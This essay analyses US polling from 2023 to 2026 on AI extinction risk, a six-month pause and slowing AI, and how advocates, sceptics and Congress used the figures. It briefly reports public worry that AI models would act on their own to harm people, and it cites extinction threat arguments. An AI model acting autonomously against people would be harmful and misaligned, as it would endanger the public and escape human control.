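There is no known 2026 result for YouGov's six-month question, and the nearest recent polls ask about different things. The most similar is a survey by the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter. Its *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until its safety is proven. Such a pause could last indefinitely, which makes it far more demanding than a six-month pause, yet support was slightly higher than in most of the 2023 polls. The condition may help explain this, because "until safety is proven" gives a reason for the pause as well as a limit, and makes opposition sound like a willingness to accept unproven technology.

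Several polls have instead asked about the speed of AI development. An Economist/YouGov poll in May 2026 found that 71% thought it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said it was too fast, 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The lower October figure is not good evidence that concern had fallen, because different organisations ran the two polls.

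A respondent who thinks AI is developing too fast may not support a pause, because they may worry that slowing down would help China, which is President Trump's argument against doing so. In the October poll, slightly fewer than half thought it extremely or very important for the government to prioritise competing with China. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought the same about keeping AI under human control.

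A December 2025 Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage potential risks to the country, and rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten chose rapid progress (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The poll had no middle option for people who wanted both. "Careful" is also an easier word to support than "pause", and a company could claim to be careful without delaying anything. An August 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, had already found a similar preference, with 72% of voters in favour of slowing AI (Public Citizen, 2026, *AI Polling Memo*).

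CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published ten days after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. A six-month pause falls between slowing and stopping, since the affected work would stop and then resume. The CBS result therefore doesn't show how many of the people who want AI slowed would accept the pause that YouGov described in 2023.

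## How advocates and sceptics used the numbers

On 5 April 2023, two days after YouGov's first poll, someone posted its results on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites popular with people who worry about risks from AI. The author correctly reported both main figures, first the 46% who were concerned about extinction and then the 69% who supported a pause. The author also warned that the question's mention of the open letter might have influenced the 69%. Later users of the figure did not always repeat this warning.

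One reader took the 46% as evidence against AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that no clear alarm would ever make it respectable to worry about advanced AI. Another replied that the concern might last only about a year before people dismissed AI risk as "a stale 2023 problem". Concern did fall, to 36% by late 2024, but it was back at 45% by spring 2026.

A more sceptical reader cited an Ipsos poll from the same month, in which only 44% supported a temporary government ban on AI until people understood it better, and concluded that YouGov was probably overestimating concern. But Ipsos asked about a harsher policy, which would be expected to get less support. It would have banned the use of AI, taking away tools people already had, while YouGov asked about pausing some kinds of development.

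In May, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to work on global problems, published *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. The article took the 46% from the 7–11 April poll "at face value" and suggested that people who talk about the risk might no longer need to worry so much about sounding like science fiction. The poll supports this fairly well. The best evidence, which the article did not use, is that only 10% of respondents thought it impossible for AI to end humanity.

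The article also described extinction by AI as "quickly becoming a common concern", but the evidence for this is weaker. YouGov had no comparable figure from before April 2023. Monmouth University had polled on a similar question, and the share worried about AI as an existential threat rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023, according to AI Impacts' list of surveys. That is real growth, but it took more than seven years.

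80,000 Hours did not use the poll as evidence that AI is dangerous. It thought the same respondents were wrong about some other threats, such as asteroids, for which it cited an estimated risk of about one in a million.

### The AI Policy Institute's poll

The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a new think tank, launched in August 2023 with a poll it had commissioned from YouGov. Its press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, reported that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 70% agreed with the CAIS statement. The institute was open about wanting to "pressure lawmakers to take action" and to shape public opinion as well as measure it.

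YouGov had asked the public about the CAIS statement seven weeks earlier, in its June poll, and 55% agreed with it. A 15-point gap is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about four points.

| | June poll | Institute's poll |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | YouGov itself | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute |
| Interviews | 1–5 June 2023 | 18–21 July 2023 |
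| Population | 2,000 adult citizens | 1,001 registered voters |
| Other questions | Effects on society, jobs, schools, AI images, a pause | Hacking, catastrophic accidents, a threat to human existence, policy proposals |
| Agree with the statement | 55% | 70% |
| Disagree | 18% | 11% |
| Agreement among those who took a side | 75% | 86% |

The difference in population probably explains some of the gap. Roughly seven in ten adult citizens are registered to vote. If 70% of registered voters also agreed with the statement in June, the total would fall to 55% only if 20% of unregistered citizens agreed. Unregistered people may well be less sure about AI, but 20% is hard to believe.

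The other questions may also have affected the answers about extinction. The institute asked voters how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by accident and how concerned they were about a threat to the human race, and it put brief arguments before many of its other questions. Anyone who had just answered such questions would find it easier to agree that extinction should be a priority. This explanation is a guess, however, because AI Impacts may not list the questions in the order YouGov asked them. The sponsor's influence would have come through choices like these and through which results it chose to promote.

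The clearest example of those choices is the institute's claim that 76% of voters "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. According to AI Impacts, the question asked about concern, and 24% were extremely concerned, 19% very concerned, 33% somewhat concerned and 18% not concerned at all. The 76% therefore includes the 33% who were somewhat concerned, which is weaker than believing in the threat. The question also offered three answers for people who were concerned and one for people who were not, whereas YouGov's own question offered two of each and found 46% concerned.

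The institute's launch announcement also left out a less helpful result, that only 49% of the same voters supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research, with 25% opposed. The announcement did direct readers to the full results. It reported that 72% favoured slowing AI down and 8% favoured speeding it up, but AI Impacts gives 12% for speeding it up and 8% for a different question, so the institute may have mixed up the two. The majority for slowing down is very large either way.

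The claims reached Washington with little scrutiny. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* repeated the 76% as the share who thought AI could threaten humanity's existence, and noted that Congress was still considering how to regulate the industry. It described the institute as a think tank that measures opinion and offers policy expertise, but did not mention that the institute campaigns for caution. The advocacy group Public Citizen was still citing the 72% in 2026.

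Daniel Colson, the institute's director, said there was "a broad consensus among Americans" at a time when nearly every issue was polarised. His poll supported the claim, with 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans concerned about a threat to humanity. In the April forum thread, one reader had joked that there was "still time to polarize it", and another guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue. That guess has held up so far. In September 2026, YouGov found that liberals were far more concerned about extinction than conservatives were.

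### Reason and the pause figure

Sceptics of AI regulation used the polls too, though *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, is the only clear example. In summer 2023, its article *Polls Reveal Americans' Fears About A.I* cited "almost 70 percent" support for a six-month pause as a sign of public fear, which the magazine considered largely unfounded. The figure comes from the 3 April poll. *Reason* mentioned the letter as background but did not say that YouGov (2023) had quoted it in the question. By then YouGov had also published its second poll, which was better evidence of unprompted opinion because it presented no arguments. A smaller majority supported a pause in that poll.

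Support for a pause is also an indirect measure of fear, because people can support a pause out of ordinary caution. The same poll found that 46% were concerned about extinction, but *Reason* did not use that figure. It argued that Americans worry mainly about jobs, citing a 2022 survey by the software company Tidio in which 52% chose AI taking over the world as the least important worry and only 5% chose AI taking jobs as the least important. This does not contradict YouGov's result, since a person can be concerned about extinction and still worry more about jobs.

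The rest of the article's argument does not rely on polls. Jim Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told the magazine that people find it easier to imagine machines replacing jobs than creating them. The economist Robin Hanson said that technologies frighten people more when they threaten to change society fundamentally, as nuclear energy did. Neither explanation shows whether the fear is justified. *Reason* concluded that blocking AI would also block future jobs and growth, but YouGov had asked only about a six-month pause on some kinds of development.

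### Congress and the Future of Life Institute

Advocates who wanted to influence Congress could also cite other polls. On the day Altman testified to the Senate, The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies, promoted a survey by the pollster Change Research. The group's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023) reported that voters trusted Congress over tech companies to set safeguards for AI by two to one. YouGov had not asked about this in April, and it did not run its poll on regulation until four days after the hearing.

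YouGov's extinction figures would have been directly relevant to the Senate's December 2023 forum on "doomsday scenarios", but three of the written statements, from people with very different views, do not mention them. Neither Bourgon (2023) nor Omaar (2023) cited any poll. In *Written statement*, Bourgon argued on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI safe, that human extinction was the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI too soon. Omaar, from a technology policy think tank, compared such fears to the worry that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the Earth.

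Janet Haven, who leads Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, told senators that action on present harms "is what the American people want" (Haven, 2023, *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). Haven cited Pew and an Axios report on another poll as evidence. Those sources can show that people worry about AI in hiring, health care and privacy, but people with these worries can also be concerned about extinction, and the sources do not show which the public would put first.

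The Future of Life Institute, whose letter had prompted YouGov's first poll, later commissioned and published its own survey, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Three-quarters of the 2,000 adults surveyed in autumn 2025 wanted strong regulation of AI development. The new survey let the institute ask about expert-level and superhuman AI, which YouGov's pause question did not mention.

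### Did respondents have a settled view?

One reader of the April forum post argued that when a pollster asks about something people know nothing about, the answers do not reflect real beliefs, are easy to sway, and do not affect how anyone acts or votes.

The institute's poll gives this objection some support. It used the same company's panel as the April polls, but 76% of its respondents were concerned about a threat to humanity's existence, compared with 46% in the April polls. According to AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), answers about extinction are very sensitive to framing, as the medians of 1% and 15% in two other surveys suggest. AI Impacts adds that people's true estimates must be much lower than 15%, because they see several other risks as bigger. This does not quite follow, because many people in YouGov's second poll thought several threats were fairly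 likely. Someone could therefore rank AI below nuclear war and still put its risk above 15%.

Another forum reader thought YouGov's question was ambiguous. People might say they were "very concerned" about the possibility of extinction because it would be terrible, even if they thought it improbable, and this could raise the reported level of concern. YouGov's second poll weakens this objection a little, because YouGov also asked about likelihood and 44% of respondents called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely.

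The main reply to the objection is that YouGov kept getting the same results. After it reordered and partly replaced its questions, it again found 46% concerned. Support for a pause when respondents were given no arguments barely changed between April and June, and in late August YouGov found 58% support for a six-month pause. (AI Impacts' September article wrongly gives this as 58% "strongly" in favour, though its own list has 36% strongly and 22% somewhat.) Rethink Priorities also found more support than opposition with a more neutral question, and YouGov's split-ballot experiment ruled out a very large effect from the wordings tested.

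Stable totals do not prove that individuals have stable opinions. If most people make up an answer on the spot but react to the same words in much the same way, the totals will barely change from one poll to the next. YouGov could check by asking the same panel members twice, but it reported no such test.

Over longer periods the answers did change, along with answers to other questions. Concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47% (YouGov, 2025). This suggests that answers to the extinction question reflect a general mood about AI, even among people who have never thought much about extinction. The mood seems real, but the exact percentage depends heavily on the question asked.

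### Concern that few people vote on

Even sincere concern may have little political effect if people care more about other things. AI Impacts noted in September 2023 that fewer than 1% of people named AI when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. In a Fox News poll that May, 56% were extremely or very concerned about AI, but it ranked 13th of 16 issues. In April, 71% of Rethink Priorities' respondents said they worried about AI in daily life "only a little bit" or "not at all".

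The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute argued in its launch release that politicians had an incentive to support slowing AI because most voters did. In the next sentence, it conceded that AI was "less salient" than other topics. This weakens the argument, since a politician gains little by siding with a majority that votes on other issues.

A participant in the forum thread replied that most people lack firm beliefs on most topics, but that the poll indicated the public would be very concerned if AI became more prominent. The participant added that the poll might encourage policymakers to act before then. A sceptic cited climate change, where over half of young people in one survey had said that humanity was doomed, yet green parties in Europe had seen no surge in support. Someone answered that voters might doubt that those parties would help, because the parties opposed nuclear power.

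Three years later, far more voters still thought AI extinction likely than considered AI a top issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted from 29 May to 3 June 2026. About 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all those polled thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

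Subtraction leaves only about 2% of voters who both thought extinction likely and ranked AI highly. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the estimate imprecise, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether people ranked AI highly. Saying that they "don't care" is an overstatement, though. A voter who can choose only two issues may pick the cost of living and health care because those problems are urgent now, and may expect extinction to be a long way off.

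Lakshya Jain, who runs political data for The Argument, expects opinion to move quickly if people start to feel the effects of AI themselves. He compared the issue to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. He also said anyone who claims to know the political consequences of AI "is lying".

AI did become more prominent in 2026. In a survey that Gizmodo reported that spring, it ranked only 29th of 39 issues but had risen more than any other. By late September, 73% told the Quinnipiac University Poll that they were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival. This fits the forum participant's prediction, although Quinnipiac's wording differs from YouGov's. Quinnipiac's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) also found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails.

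People who prefer such candidates may still vote on other issues. Shortly before the midterm elections of 3 November, Saad (2026) reported for Gallup in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that the economy, health care and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. It also cites a separate poll on a far more immediate matter than extinction, in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community.
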